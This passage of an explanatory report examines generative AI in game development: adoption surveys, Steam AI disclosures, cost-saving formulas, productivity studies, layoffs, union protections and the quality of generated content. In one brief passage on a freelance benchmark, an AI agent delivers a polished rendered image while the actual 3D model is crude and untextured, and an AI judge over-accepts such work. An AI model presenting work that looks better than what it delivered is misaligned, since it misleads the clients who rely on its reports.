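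A hybrid could save a studio much of the modelling and texturing, but a person or an AI agent would still have to lay out the town, write the rules and test the quests. A hybrid game also needs more computing power to run. AlayaRenderer-Flash draws the open-source racing game *SuperTuxKart* at 30 frames a second while a physics engine runs the race. The network needed extra training for that one game. Its developers measured that speed on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre chip, whereas the original game runs on an ordinary laptop.

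## What do studios use generative AI for, and how much does it save?

Game studios use generative AI mostly for small jobs, such as summarising documents, fixing code and trying out ideas for a scene. Few use it to build game worlds. Executives who say it is cutting their costs tend not to give figures, so the best measurements come from other kinds of software company.

### Why one survey finds 40% and another 94%

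GDC's *State of the Game Industry* (2026) is an annual survey by the organisers of the Game Developers Conference. The November edition covered more than 2,600 people in 69 countries (Takahashi, 2026, *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption*), about 63% of whom live in the United States (GamesRadar+, *More game devs are using gen AI compared to last year*). Of all respondents, 40% said they use generative AI in their work, up from 36% a year earlier. Outside the United States, the figure was 44%.

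AI use varies with the type of game. IT之家's *GDC调查：40%游戏产业从业者在使用AI，55%对其持批评态度* (2026), a Chinese report on the GDC survey, says that 70% of people at mobile-only studios use AI, as do 58% of people working on free-to-play games. Both figures are well above the 40% average, so the share among developers of big-budget console games is probably below it.

Among respondents, 55% said generative AI is having a negative effect on the industry, 8% called the effect positive, and most of the rest called it mixed. In 2024, 18% had called it negative and 21% positive. Since 40% use the technology and 8% call its effect positive, at least four in five users did not call it positive. Testers and community support staff were the most critical, with 76% calling the effect negative.

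VGC's *Report finds that 94% of studios use AI* (2026) covers a survey with a very different result. Between April and September, the consultancy Vivrato interviewed 101 senior people, mostly at studios in North America and Europe, and 94% said their studio used AI in at least one of nine stages of production. But Vivrato counted more than generative AI. Its founder, Adam Boyes, mentioned rule-based automation in testing and models that predict which players will quit. And 52% of respondents rated how deeply AI was built into production at three or lower on a scale up to ten.

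Even if both used the same definition of AI, a survey of studios would give a higher figure than a survey of people, because a studio counts as using AI if just one person there does. If each developer had an independent 40% chance of using AI, a studio of ten would have at least one user 99% of the time (1 − 0.6¹⁰). Colleagues' choices aren't independent, since employers set rules, but the calculation shows that 40% and 94% can both be right.

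A third set of figures comes from Steam, where developers have had to disclose AI-generated content since January 2024. GamesRadar+'s *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*, which uses counts from the Steam-tracking site SteamDB, reports that 12% of games released in 2024 had an AI disclosure. The share rose to 22% in 2025 and to 42% of the 29,554 games released in the first eleven months of 2026. The monthly share rose from 1.7% in January 2024 (松本, *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示*, 2026) to 53% in November 2026 (Output Lag, *Steam released 5,253 games in November*, 2026). A separate count, GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures*, puts the share for 2026 as a whole at 41%. GaugeDB warns that a game without a disclosure may still contain AI, because developers report their own use.

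Steam's figures count every game equally, regardless of team size or development time, so they mainly describe small developers. The share of games using AI can also rise without any existing developer changing its methods. If 20 of 100 monthly releases used AI, and newcomers then added 80 games that used it, the share would jump from 20% to 56%. Something like this has been happening, as games using AI account for 60% to 90% of the growth in monthly releases, according to GamesRadar+'s *Steam study of over 53,000 games*.

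The consultancy BCG (2025) estimated that about half of all studios use AI. It inferred this from Steam disclosures rather than a survey. At the time, about 7,300 games on Steam disclosed AI use, including roughly 20% of new games. The estimate is much less certain than these counts, because converting a share of games into a share of studios requires assumptions about undisclosed use or how many games each studio makes.

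### Concept work and placeholders

Crystal Dynamics, the studio behind recent *Tomb Raider* games, says it uses generative AI while designing a level for *Tomb Raider: Legacy of Atlantis*. The AI helps the team visualise an object in a scene before anyone spends time building it. If the object works, artists then make it from scratch. The experience director, Jeff Adams, said that people had made all the finished content, according to a news item by Devin Becker in Naavik's newsletter *World Models' Transformative Role in Gaming*.

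These pictures do a similar job to a placeholder, a temporary asset that lets a team judge or play a scene before the real one exists. If a designer wants a stuffed bear in the pawnshop window and it looks wrong in a generated picture, the studio has lost a few minutes instead of a week of a modeller's time. The saving is hard to measure because studios don't record the assets they decided not to make. Placeholders are also risky because someone has to remember to replace every one. Becker notes that the subject usually comes up when teams are caught "accidentally" shipping generated assets.

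In the GDC survey, 22% of AI users, or about 9% of all respondents, said they use AI for concept art or visual ideas. Francois Courset, who wrote the same newsletter's main essay, expects world models to be useful first at this early stage, for drafting places and moods before a team commits to full production.

### Assets that reach the player

We Love It's *AI Disclosures* sorts the disclosures of 18,364 released Steam games by what the developers used AI for. A game can appear in several rows.

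| Use | Games | Share of games that disclose AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2D images, including textures and concept art | 12,043 | 65.6% |
| Marketing images | 5,303 | 28.9% |
| Music | 3,160 | 17.2% |
| Translation | 3,120 | 17.0% |
| Code | 2,556 | 13.9% |
| Writing | 2,497 | 13.6% |
| Voices | 1,774 | 9.7% |
| 3D models | 988 | 5.4% |
| Live generation during play | 410 | 2.2% |
| Animation | 398 | 2.2% |
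| Level or world design | 149 | 0.8% |
| Testing | 130 | 0.7% |

In the GDC survey, by contrast, 56% of AI users use the technology for code and only 8% (about 3% of all respondents) use it for production art or final assets. Part of the reason is probably that solo developers can't afford an illustrator, while many GDC respondents work alongside artists. Developers may also be more likely to disclose AI-generated art than code because players can see the art.

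Few of these games used AI for the tasks most relevant to open worlds. Only 149 used it to design levels or worlds, and fewer than a thousand used it for 3D models. Among unreleased games, the share using it for 3D models is higher, at 8.0%, but the share using it for level and world design is still only 0.9%.

Some expensive games also disclose AI use, including *Crimson Desert*, *Arc Raiders* and *NBA 2K27*. A disclosure can cover a few textures or a large part of the game, so it doesn't show that AI saved much money. The publisher Electronic Arts (EA) announced a partnership with Stability AI, a developer of image generators, in October 2025. EA promised to "reimagine how content is built", according to BCG. This doesn't count as a confirmed use until EA identifies something it has made this way.

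### Code, testing and live characters

Coding is the most common production task for AI in the GDC survey, and some developers have given AI nearly all of it. Rod Humble, who runs the studio Megastructure, described a system in which agents write features, many other agents test them, and software publishes the new version automatically. The software coordinating the agents took six months of full-time agent coding to build, according to *Rod Humble and Luke Dicken size up AI’s real impact* (Feld, 2026). Humble called it "the hardest thing I've ever done" and advised other developers not to try it.

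Some studios use AI to test games, although testing hardly appears in the Steam disclosures. Riot Games has built a playtesting agent called Buddy, and TITAN already tests commercial games. Players never see the output of such tools, so developers have little reason to mention them on a store page. At the same event as Humble, the consultant Tadhg Kelly warned of a team that had delegated so much playtesting to agents that nobody was looking at the game.

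Characters that respond live are rarer. Krafton, the South Korean company behind the shooter *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, opened a public test of one in 2026. In the Ally Duo mode, the player teams up with Ella, who follows spoken commands, collects items and adjusts her tactics to the state of the match. A small language model runs on the player's machine, so Krafton doesn't have to pay to run it in a data centre. Becker notes that Krafton first announced the idea in October 2025 and took much longer than expected to deliver it. Ella is an extra feature, so she adds to development costs even if she keeps people playing.

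Take-Two, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto*, has claimed the widest use. Shortly after Google released Project Genie, chief executive Strauss Zelnick told investors that the company had "hundreds of pilots and implementations", according to PC Gamer's *'We're actively embracing generative AI,' Take-Two boss says*. Companies abandon many pilots, and Zelnick didn't separate them from the tools in regular use, so the number doesn't measure how much of Take-Two's production depends on AI.

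### The most a cheaper task can save

Suppose a task takes up a share *s* of a game's budget, and AI makes it *k* times cheaper. The task now costs *s*/*k*, and the rest of the budget stays the same, so the whole budget falls by

s − s/k = s(1 − 1/k)

If making assets takes 30% of the budget, halving that cost saves 15% of the budget. A better asset generator can save at most 30%, even if it makes assets free.

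| Task's share of the budget | Twice as cheap | Ten times as cheap | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| 30% | 15% | 27% | 30% |
| 50% | 25% | 45% | 50% |

The first reductions in a task's cost save the most. If a task accounts for 30% of the budget, halving its cost saves 15% of the budget, but cutting it from a tenth of its original cost to nothing saves only 3%. A studio that already has a good generator would do better to look for a second task to automate.

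The formula leaves out checking and rework. Let *c* be the cost of checking the AI's results, as a fraction of what the task used to cost, and let *r* be the fraction of the work that people have to redo by hand. The saving becomes

s(1 − 1/k − c − r)

If a studio spends 30% of a $200 million game budget on assets, a generator that cuts the cost of making them to a tenth would save 27% of the budget, or $54 million, with no checking or rework. If checking costs a fifth of the original asset cost and artists redo 15% of the assets, the saving drops to 16.5%, or $33 million. With a weaker tool that only halves the cost of making assets, the budget would rise by 1.5% if checking costs a quarter of the original asset cost and artists redo 30% of the work.

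Checking generated content can easily take longer than generating it. In the fishing town, generating 500 buildings took about four hours and inspecting them took 83. A faster generator would barely have reduced the total time, but a better automatic test could have saved weeks.

Setting up the tools also takes time and money, which reduces the saving. Humble's setup took six months. A large studio can spread the expense over more work than a small one can. Luke Dicken, who used to lead AI at Take-Two, said at the same event that studios are burning through money by chasing every new tool. He expects the industry to settle on a common set of tools in three to five years. Marketing costs make the saving a smaller share of a game's total budget. The unnamed game cost $660 million to develop and nearly as much again to market, so a 15% cut in its development budget would save $99 million, or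 about 8% of the total.

These limits make some vendors' claims look doubtful. BCG mentions vendors who say their game-generating tools can speed up development by 90%. If that means a game takes a tenth of the work, the tools would have to do at least 90% of the job, which includes design, approval and testing. If it means developers work 1.9 times as fast, the work falls by 47%, which is still a large reduction for a big studio. A small browser game made from a prompt might reach either figure, but no confirmed use comes close to either for an open-world game.

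### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output per engineer within twelve months. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before adding them to the product. The researchers collected 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

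Output per developer barely changed when the company announced the goal, but it was nearly double by the tenth month. Developers' pull requests rose by about 12% when they began using AI, and kept rising as they gained experience. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He et al. compared the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. With strict controls for the calendar month, AI accounted for a rise of about 50%, so other changes may explain part of the near-doubling.

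The extra pull requests were larger than before and contained more new features and bug fixes, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The share of changes the company had to undo didn't rise, which is a good sign for quality, although this measure misses faults that nobody has noticed yet.

Much of the gain meant more work for reviewers, who each had to handle about twice as many pull requests. People increasingly approved changes without comment, while automated reviewers took over more of the checking. The extra review work is the cost *c* in the savings formula, which He and colleagues didn't convert into money. Twice as many pull requests also doesn't mean that the software cost half as much.

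Conditions at the company were also unusually favorable to AI. Its developers could use the tools without limit, and He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound rather than an industry average. The gains were larger in code projects started since 2022, and there was almost no gain in old ones.

### Much more code, a few more releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied a much larger group of over 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It matched AI users with similar developers and compared the two groups after the users adopted each generation of tools. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative rise was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own.

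Much less of this extra code reached the public. The 180% rise in commits corresponded to a 50% rise in the number of projects and a 30% rise in releases. Conversational assistants led to 741% more lines of code but only 20% more releases, according to Quartz (2026). In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total usage.

Their explanation is that AI and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that output always needs the two in fixed proportions. The standard formula shows how restrictive this is. If human effort H and AI effort A have equal weight, output is

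Y = (½H⁻³ + ½A⁻³)^(−1/3)

With H and A both equal to one, output is one. Doubling the AI effort raises output to 1.21. Unlimited AI effort raises it only to 1.26, because people still have to decide what to build, review it and approve the release. The example assumes equal weights, but output would have an upper limit with any weights.

The savings formula gives a similar result. A 180% rise means 2.8 times as many commits. If coding made up 36% of the work on a release and became 2.8 times as fast, the same team could make 30% more releases.

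Demirer told MIT Sloan that managers should look for where people spend too much time and ask whether AI can help there. For the pawnshop team, that might be the third round of repairs after someone thickens a wall, rather than writing the first version of the alarm script.

### What carries over to games

Games contain a lot of software, so some of these findings should apply to them. Game programmers also review one another's changes, so a studio that produces code twice as fast will have to do more reviewing or trust automated reviewers. Because the results were weak in old code, studios that reuse an engine for many years may gain less than a new studio with a new project.

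But neither study measured art, animation, music or acting, which take up much of an open-world budget. If programming were 20% of the budget and became 2.8 times cheaper, the studio would save 13% of its budget, before the cost of checking the code. The studies also can't show whether players would enjoy the result. Testers can check whether a payroll program produces the right payslips, but a robbery mission in a game may run without errors and still be dull.

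A software company can publish a small improvement every week, while an open-world studio may work for five years before its first release. If AI helps an artist finish the pawnshop early, the studio can't sell the shop on its own. If the shop is ready in March but its quest isn't ready until June, the artist has saved labour without bringing the game's release any closer.

Both studies also predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which can write a small game from a prompt. Newer agents will probably do more of the reviewing and testing that held back releases, so a repeat of either study could find a larger gain. For now, the 30% rise in releases is a better basis for forecasts about studios than the 180% rise in commits, because studios earn money from games rather than code.

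### Keep the money or build a larger world?

A studio that makes its assets for less can spend less on the game or make more assets. Executives and consultants mostly talk about the second option. Zelnick promised investors lower costs, but also said AI would free creative staff from mundane tasks and let them make games "even more beautiful, and even more engaging". BCG puts the cost of an AAA game at up to $300 million, and advises studios to spend their savings on more ambitious games instead of treating AI only as a way to cut that cost. Both have reasons to prefer this account, since staff and players will accept it more readily than talk of layoffs.

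Game tools have improved greatly since the 1980s, yet budgets have kept rising. Rockstar put more than ten times as many animations into its newest game as into *Grand Theft Auto V*. When rivals can buy the same tools, a studio that keeps all its savings may end up with a game that looks small beside theirs.

Cheaper assets pay for less extra world than they seem to. Suppose a studio spends 30% of its budget on assets, 40% on other work that grows with the world, such as quests and testing, and 30% on work that doesn't. If AI halves the cost of each asset and the studio makes *m* times as much world, the new budget as a fraction of the old one is

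0.15m + 0.4m + 0.3

If assets cost half as much, a studio that keeps its world the same size (*m* = 1) saves 15%. For the original budget, it can make a world 27% larger. If it doubles the world, the budget rises by 40%. Even if assets were free, the original budget would cover a world only 75% larger, because the studio would still have to pay people to fill it with quests and test them.

Karl Slatoff, Take-Two's president, made a similar point about Project Genie, calling world creation "a very, very small component" of the company's work, alongside story, mission structure and emotional connection. He may be understating the labour in a world like *Grand Theft Auto VI*'s, where designers worked on every pedestrian, but his point is a good reason not to expect a world generator to halve Take-Two's budgets.

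On Steam, some of the saved effort is going into making more games instead of larger ones. Developers released 40% more games there in the first eleven months of 2026 than in all of 2025, and most of that growth comes from games that use AI. The growth is weak evidence about publishers that release a handful of expensive games a year.

It is too early to know whether today's tools would lead those publishers to spend less or build more. The budgets of today's big releases can't show this, because those games were designed, staffed and largely paid for before agents could do much of the work. An open-world game that began production in 2025 and takes five years won't come out until 2030.

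## What happens to the people who make games?

Tens of thousands of game workers have lost their jobs since 2022, but the worst of the layoffs came before generative AI could do much of their work. The best evidence that AI is taking work away concerns freelance illustrators and writers. For most other game jobs, the only evidence comes from interviews, company targets and comparisons with other industries.

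### How many people have lost their jobs

Estimates put job losses in the game industry at about 8,500 in 2022, 10,500 in 2023, 15,650 in 2024 and 9,200 in 2025. Another estimate puts the total at 45,000 by July 2025, more than the 43,850 those annual figures add up to, so all these figures are approximate.

In GDC's November 2026 survey, 34% of respondents said they had been laid off in the previous two years, up from 28% in the previous survey. GamesRadar+'s *34% of game devs were laid off in the past 2 years* gives the share as 39% in the United States and 26% elsewhere. Of those laid off, 54% hadn't found another job, and 27% of these job-seekers had sent at least 100 applications. 林 (2026) reports in *遊戲開發者大會報告* that 21% of all respondents were unemployed, up from 13% a year earlier. Layoffs account for about 18 of those 21 percentage points (54% of 34%).

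The worldwide figure of 34% is probably too high, because 63% of respondents were American. If a third had been American, the same national rates would give 30%. But the American rate itself rose from 33% to 39% between the two editions, so the mix of countries doesn't explain the increase. The survey also misses people who lost their jobs and left the industry, since they are unlikely to fill in a form for game developers.

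### Why the layoffs don't show that AI caused them

Employers have mostly given reasons other than AI for layoffs. In GDC's survey from early 2025, 22% of respondents said their company had blamed restructuring, 18% falling revenue and 15% changes in the market. Another 19% said they were given no reason. "Restructuring" mostly describes the layoffs rather than explaining them.

Game companies had hired staff and bought studios as if the growth of 2020 would last. Spending on console games rose by about a third that year, when people were stuck at home, then by 0.7% in 2021, and fell by 3.4% in 2022. Embracer, a Swedish group that had bought dozens of studios, lost a $2 billion deal in 2023 and eventually cut 7,761 jobs and 80 projects.

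Higher interest rates hurt games with long development times because these games earn nothing until release. Suppose a studio borrows $40 million at the end of each year for five years. At 2% interest it owes $208 million when the game comes out, and at 7% it owes $230 million. The extra $22 million would pay about 180 developers for a year, at the $120,000 each assumed earlier.

The timing also suggests that AI was not the main cause of the early layoffs. They began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and peaked in January 2024, when no model could build even a small game unaided. This argument is much weaker for 2026, although this year's cuts have other explanations too. Microsoft has restructured its Xbox division, and a group of investors that includes Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund has bought Electronic Arts, which led to more closures. The Financial Times reported in 2025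 that EA's buyers were counting on AI to lower its costs. If so, some people may lose their jobs because an indebted owner expects AI to do the work later, whether or not it can now.

Game workers can lose their jobs because of AI even when it does none of their work. Data centres have been buying so much computer memory that consoles and PCs are becoming more expensive, which leaves players with less to spend on games.

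Employers' explanations for job cuts won't settle whether AI caused them. Companies across all sectors attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. But a chief executive might rather blame AI than poor sales when talking to investors. A game publisher has an incentive to play down AI's role, because many players dislike AI.

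A better method is to compare workers who face the same business conditions but differ in how much of their work AI can do. If a studio cuts 30% of its animators and 45% of its concept artists, the extra 15 percentage points might be due to AI. But concept artists do much of their work early in a project, so a studio that cancels new games would cut them first even without AI. No published study seems to have made this comparison for game studios.

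In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, the economists Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied job posts on a large freelance platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to posts for work that was harder to automate. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. A weak economy would have affected both groups, so AI is a likely cause of the gap. The clients came from many industries, but game studios buy the same kinds of work.

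### Job by job

Each occupation that fills an open world loses some tasks to AI and gains others.

| Occupation | Tasks AI can take over | Tasks AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Concept artists | Mood pictures, variations on a design | Correcting generated images, keeping a style consistent |
| Environment artists | Simple props, textures | Repairing meshes, making kits for programs to combine |
| Level designers | Rough layouts, scattering objects | Writing layout rules, playing through the results |
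| Writers | Item descriptions, remarks by passers-by | Editing, checking that the lines fit the story |
| Voice actors | Temporary recordings, minor lines | Recording and licensing a digital copy of a voice |
| Testers | Repeating old checks | Setting goals for agents, judging their bug reports |
| Programmers | Routine code, many bug fixes | Directing agents, reviewing their changes |
| Outsourcing firms | Simple assets, first translations | Cleaning up what a client has generated |

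The added tasks may pay less. In April 2023, the news site Rest of World interviewed game illustrators in China. A freelancer who used to earn up to $1,000 for a poster was getting offers to correct AI images at a tenth of the old rate. A recruiter in Hangzhou said illustrator vacancies had dropped by about 70% in a year, but also blamed regulation and the economy. These are individual accounts from early in the technology's spread, but they show how an artist can keep working and still lose most of their income.

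The boldest claims about environment art come from companies that sell the AI tools. Ethan Hu, founder of Meshy, said a good 3D model used to take two weeks and $1,000 and now takes a minute and $2, according to a syndicated feature on Asianet Newsable. Some developers in the same feature call generated objects "extremely chaotic" and say they need extensive repairs. If an artist spends two days on repairs at the old rate of $100 a working day, the model costs $202. That is still 80% cheaper, but $200 of it pays for the artist's work.

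The most direct account of AI replacing level designers and writers comes from employees of King, which makes the puzzle game *Candy Crush Saga*. In July 2025, they anonymously told the trade site MobileGamer.biz that King was laying off level designers and copywriters who had spent months building AI tools for their own jobs. A *Candy Crush* level is a small puzzle board that software can play thousands of times, so designing one is much easier to automate than designing a city district. Embark Studios has used synthetic voices for minor lines in *Arc Raiders*. The voices were made from recordings of actors whom the studio paid for this purpose.

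Testers face the clearest corporate target for automation. The Japanese publisher Square Enix said in 2025 that it wanted AI to do 70% of its quality assurance and debugging by the end of 2027. Riot's playtesting agent Buddy makes part of that goal believable, although its runs didn't test combat. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, names playtesting a real-time game as a job that AI still can't do, though a skilled person can do it quickly.

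Programmers increasingly supervise AI agents that write the code. Feld reports that Rod Humble, whose studio has agents write its features, tells other developers to "keep your filthy monkey hands out of the codebase." *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

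Job losses at outsourcing firms are the hardest to see. If a studio generates 100 props instead of ordering them from a contractor, nobody at the studio loses a job, but the contractor may hire fewer people next year. Large publishers rely heavily on such firms, and the biggest, Keywords Studios, has about 11,000 employees, so layoff counts could miss much of AI's effect. Some of the work is also changing rather than disappearing. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Both companies benefit from that finding, and it doesn't show whether the total amount of freelance work rose.

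### What happened to Take-Two's AI team

Jobs in AI aren't necessarily safe either. On 7 April 2026, the fan site behind Twogpedia's *Take-Two CEO on AI Use* (2026) reported that Take-Two had cut its entire AI team in a restructuring, including its head of AI, Luke Dicken. The report is almost certainly right about Dicken, because Feld called him the company's "former head of AI" in November. The claim about the whole team is less certain, because it comes from a one-line item with no company statement.

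Even if the report is accurate, Take-Two hasn't necessarily given up on AI. The hundreds of pilots and implementations that Zelnick described two months earlier, some of them inside the company's studios, could continue without a central team. He also said AI had played no part in developing *Grand Theft Auto VI*. Rockstar nearly doubled its staff while making that game, so its hiring shows how much labour a dense world takes without generative AI.

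### AI as a freelancer

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests how often an AI agent can complete a freelance project well enough for a client to accept it. It uses 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork. Each includes the client's brief, any files the client supplied and the work the freelancer delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

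An agent gets the brief and the files and must produce finished work. Three people then compare the result with the freelancer's version. The project counts as automated if at least two of them judge that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good.

Several of the index's 23 categories resemble game work: game design and development, game art, 3D modelling, animation, illustration and audio. In one project, the client wants a browser game called "Mega Merge", in which falling objects combine into bigger ones. The index leaves out quality assurance and any job that requires a team or conversations with the client, so it includes nothing like the pawnshop, which eight or nine people pass back and forth.

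| Results published | Best model | Projects automated |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last score, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, is nearly twice that of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which both scored about 21%. In 13 months, the best result rose from about 6 of 240 projects to about 99.

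In the first round, judges found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work and missing parts in 36%. One common fault was inconsistency between 3D views, such as a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next, which would make the work unusable in a game. The agents did better with sound, and some matched the professionals on jobs such as making sound effects for a retro video game.

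Part of the later improvement came from a better setup rather than from the models themselves. By July, the Center for AI Safety was giving each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised its work. The gain is still real, because a studio could use the same setup.

Clients also have to check what they get. For one July project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. An AI judge that the Center tested accepted two to three times as much work from the newest models as human judges did. A studio would be easy to fool if it couldn't open the file and inspect the mesh.

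Even at a 41.3% success rate, AI is cheaper only for more expensive projects. Suppose a client always tries an agent first and hires a person if the agent fails. If each attempt costs $150, the spending limit the Center set for Fable 5, a $200 project costs an average of 150 + 0.587 × 200 = $267, so hiring a person straight away would be cheaper. The agent saves money on projects above about $363, and it saves $111 on a $633 project, the average in the index. These figures leave out the time spent checking the agent's work. The threshold will probably drop, because many attempts will cost less than the limit and prices are falling.

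The overall score doesn't show how well AI does on game projects, and finishing a project is not the same as doing a job. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks, and none met its standard for employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra*).

### Can small teams make larger games?

Optimists expect AI to let small teams make games that once needed large teams. Davy Chadwick, an AI consultant, told Asianet Newsable that studios would be able to merge several roles into one and raise developers' output by 30 to 40%. With a 35% increase, a 300-person studio could make the same game with about 222 people, or keep everyone and make a bigger game.

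Small teams have had large successes. *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, one of the most praised games of 2025, came from a French studio with a core team of about 30. AI doesn't explain its success, and the team also relied on an off-the-shelf engine and outside contractors. The small games that people made with AI agents in 2026 are better evidence of what AI adds, and none is close to a commercial open world.

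Even if the optimists are right about what small teams can make, employment could fall. If 10 people can do the work of 100, keeping everyone employed would take 10 times as many teams, and each would need funding and players. Developers are releasing far more games on Steam than a year ago, yet the share of GDC survey respondents without a job has risen.

Small studios may be less safe to work for than layoff figures suggest. 林 reports that in the GDC survey, 68% of people at AAA studios said their company had laid people off in the past year, compared with 14% at new independent studios. Size alone could produce a gap like this. If every job had a 2% chance of being cut, a five-person studio would have about a 10% chance of laying anyone off, while a 500-person studio would be almost certain to.

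### Where would the next senior artists learn?

A new environment artist often starts by making bins, crates and street lamps, because they are simple and a mistake in one does little harm. They are also the assets that AI generates best. If studios stop paying people to make them, beginners lose the work that teaches them how a mesh fits into a game. Respondents to the GDC survey worried that relying on AI would keep young developers from building essential skills.

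If studios stopped hiring junior artists, the shortage of senior artists would take years to appear. Suppose a studio needs 40 senior artists, two leave each year, and half of all juniors become senior after five years. The studio then has to hire four juniors a year. If it stops hiring them, it saves their salaries immediately and doesn't run short of seniors until the last juniors have been promoted. It can also hire seniors whom other studios trained, so each studio has a reason to let its rivals do the training.

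The best evidence that this is happening comes from outside games. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to compare workers of different ages and occupations within the same companies. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady. Because they compared workers within companies, a general hiring freeze or a failed product can't easily explain the gap. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks the same trends on a public dashboard.

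Wilmers and colleagues found a similar change at Anthropic, where junior positions make up a smaller share of technical hiring as agents do more of the work. Managers there now put more weight on judgement and independent work, which beginners have had little chance to show. Anthropic sells AI and uses it far more than any game studio, so it may be an early example or just an unusual one.

Layoffs could keep beginners out of the games industry even without AI. When a fifth of the workforce is looking for a job, a studio can fill a junior post with someone who has already shipped three games. With AI, a student can now build a playable game alone and show it to employers, but this may not teach them to repair a character model whose knee creases in the wrong place. Comparing job advertisements by experience and occupation could show whether junior art posts are disappearing faster than junior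 posts in work that AI does badly.

### What workers have won

Actors have the strongest protection so far. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, went on strike against the largest game companies in July 2024, mainly over AI. It suspended the strike in June 2025, and 95% of voting members approved the new agreement in July. A company now needs a performer's consent to use a digital replica of their voice or movements, and has to disclose how it will use the replica. Performers can also withdraw consent during a strike, which prevents a company from using their replicas to make new material. Pay rose by 15.17% immediately, with three further increases of 3% bringing the total to about 26% by November 2027.

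Consent rules offer less protection against a synthetic voice that resembles nobody in particular, and an American contract doesn't cover most foreign versions of a game. In August 2025, Françoise Cadol, the French voice of Lara Croft, took legal action over lines in a remastered *Tomb Raider* collection that sounded like an AI copy of her voice. The publisher, Aspyr, blamed an outside partner and removed the lines.

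Artists and programmers have less to bargain with than actors, who can refuse to let a company copy their voices. An environment artist has usually signed over the rights to the objects they make. Their unions therefore ask for a say in how the studio uses AI. In December 2023, testers at ZeniMax, the Microsoft subsidiary that owns the makers of *Skyrim*, won a promise that the company would notify their union when AI might affect their work and negotiate over the effects on request. The promise doesn't prevent layoffs, but it gives the union a chance to bargain before they happen. In GDC's survey from early 2026, 82% of American respondents supported unions for game workers.

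European workers have made broader demands. French dubbing actors have campaigned for laws against cloning their voices without consent. The French game workers' union STJV called a national strike in February 2025 to demand an end to layoffs and a say for employees in company decisions. German law already gives workers some influence through works councils, which exist only at studios where employees have elected one. An employer has to inform the council when it plans to introduce AI, and the council can bring in an expert at the employer's expense.

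## Does mass-produced content make games better, worse or more alike?

A studio that generates a lot of content can end up with a dull game even if every piece is well made. Every pawnshop might look convincing but have the same guitar in the window. Or the shops might differ but have nothing to do with the towns around them. Researchers have mostly studied variety, usually in short pieces of writing. There is less evidence on the quality of generated games, and hardly any on whether players care whether somebody planned what they find.

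### How good is one generated item?

Players often don't notice AI-generated content. The game designer and lecturer Mike Cook said in The Star's *Video game creators fear AI could grab the controller* (2025) that studios mostly used it in very small ways, such as dubbing, illustrations and help with code.

Steam reviews are a rough measure of quality. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (Madanamootoo and Alla, 2026) compared a sample of games that disclose AI use with games that don't. The median AI game had 85.9% positive reviews, but only 14.1% of the AI games scored above 95%, compared with 79.2% of the others. The comparison exaggerates any effect of AI, because the other group consisted of well-liked games, none of them below 80%. Some players also mark a game down for its AI label. The figures show that games made with some AI can be decent, but are only weak evidence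 that excellent ones are rarer.

*AAAWorld* (2026) tests games that AI models wrote. People play each game before rating it, and its score is a percentage of a reference game's quality. The benchmark covers 1,001 games and includes a trained AI reviewer whose scores differ from people's by about seven points on average. Because people rate each game separately, a collection of very similar games could still score well.

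The few direct comparisons between AI and human designers are old. In *The Ink Splotch Effect* (2024), players tried three prototypes without knowing who had designed them: a basic game, one with a human designer's additions and one with ChatGPT's. The survey *Large Language Models and Games* (2024) reports that players found an AI model's suggested features less compelling than a designer's. Today's models are far stronger, so a new test could easily have a different result.

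Content can also score well on quality but lack variety. In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work* (2025), an AI model working alone wrote 100 campaigns that all scored 8 out of 10 for quality. On a separate scale that measures how much a campaign differs from the average one, they had a mean score of 32, compared with 52 to 57 for campaigns by people working with AI.

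### Do people who use AI make more similar work?

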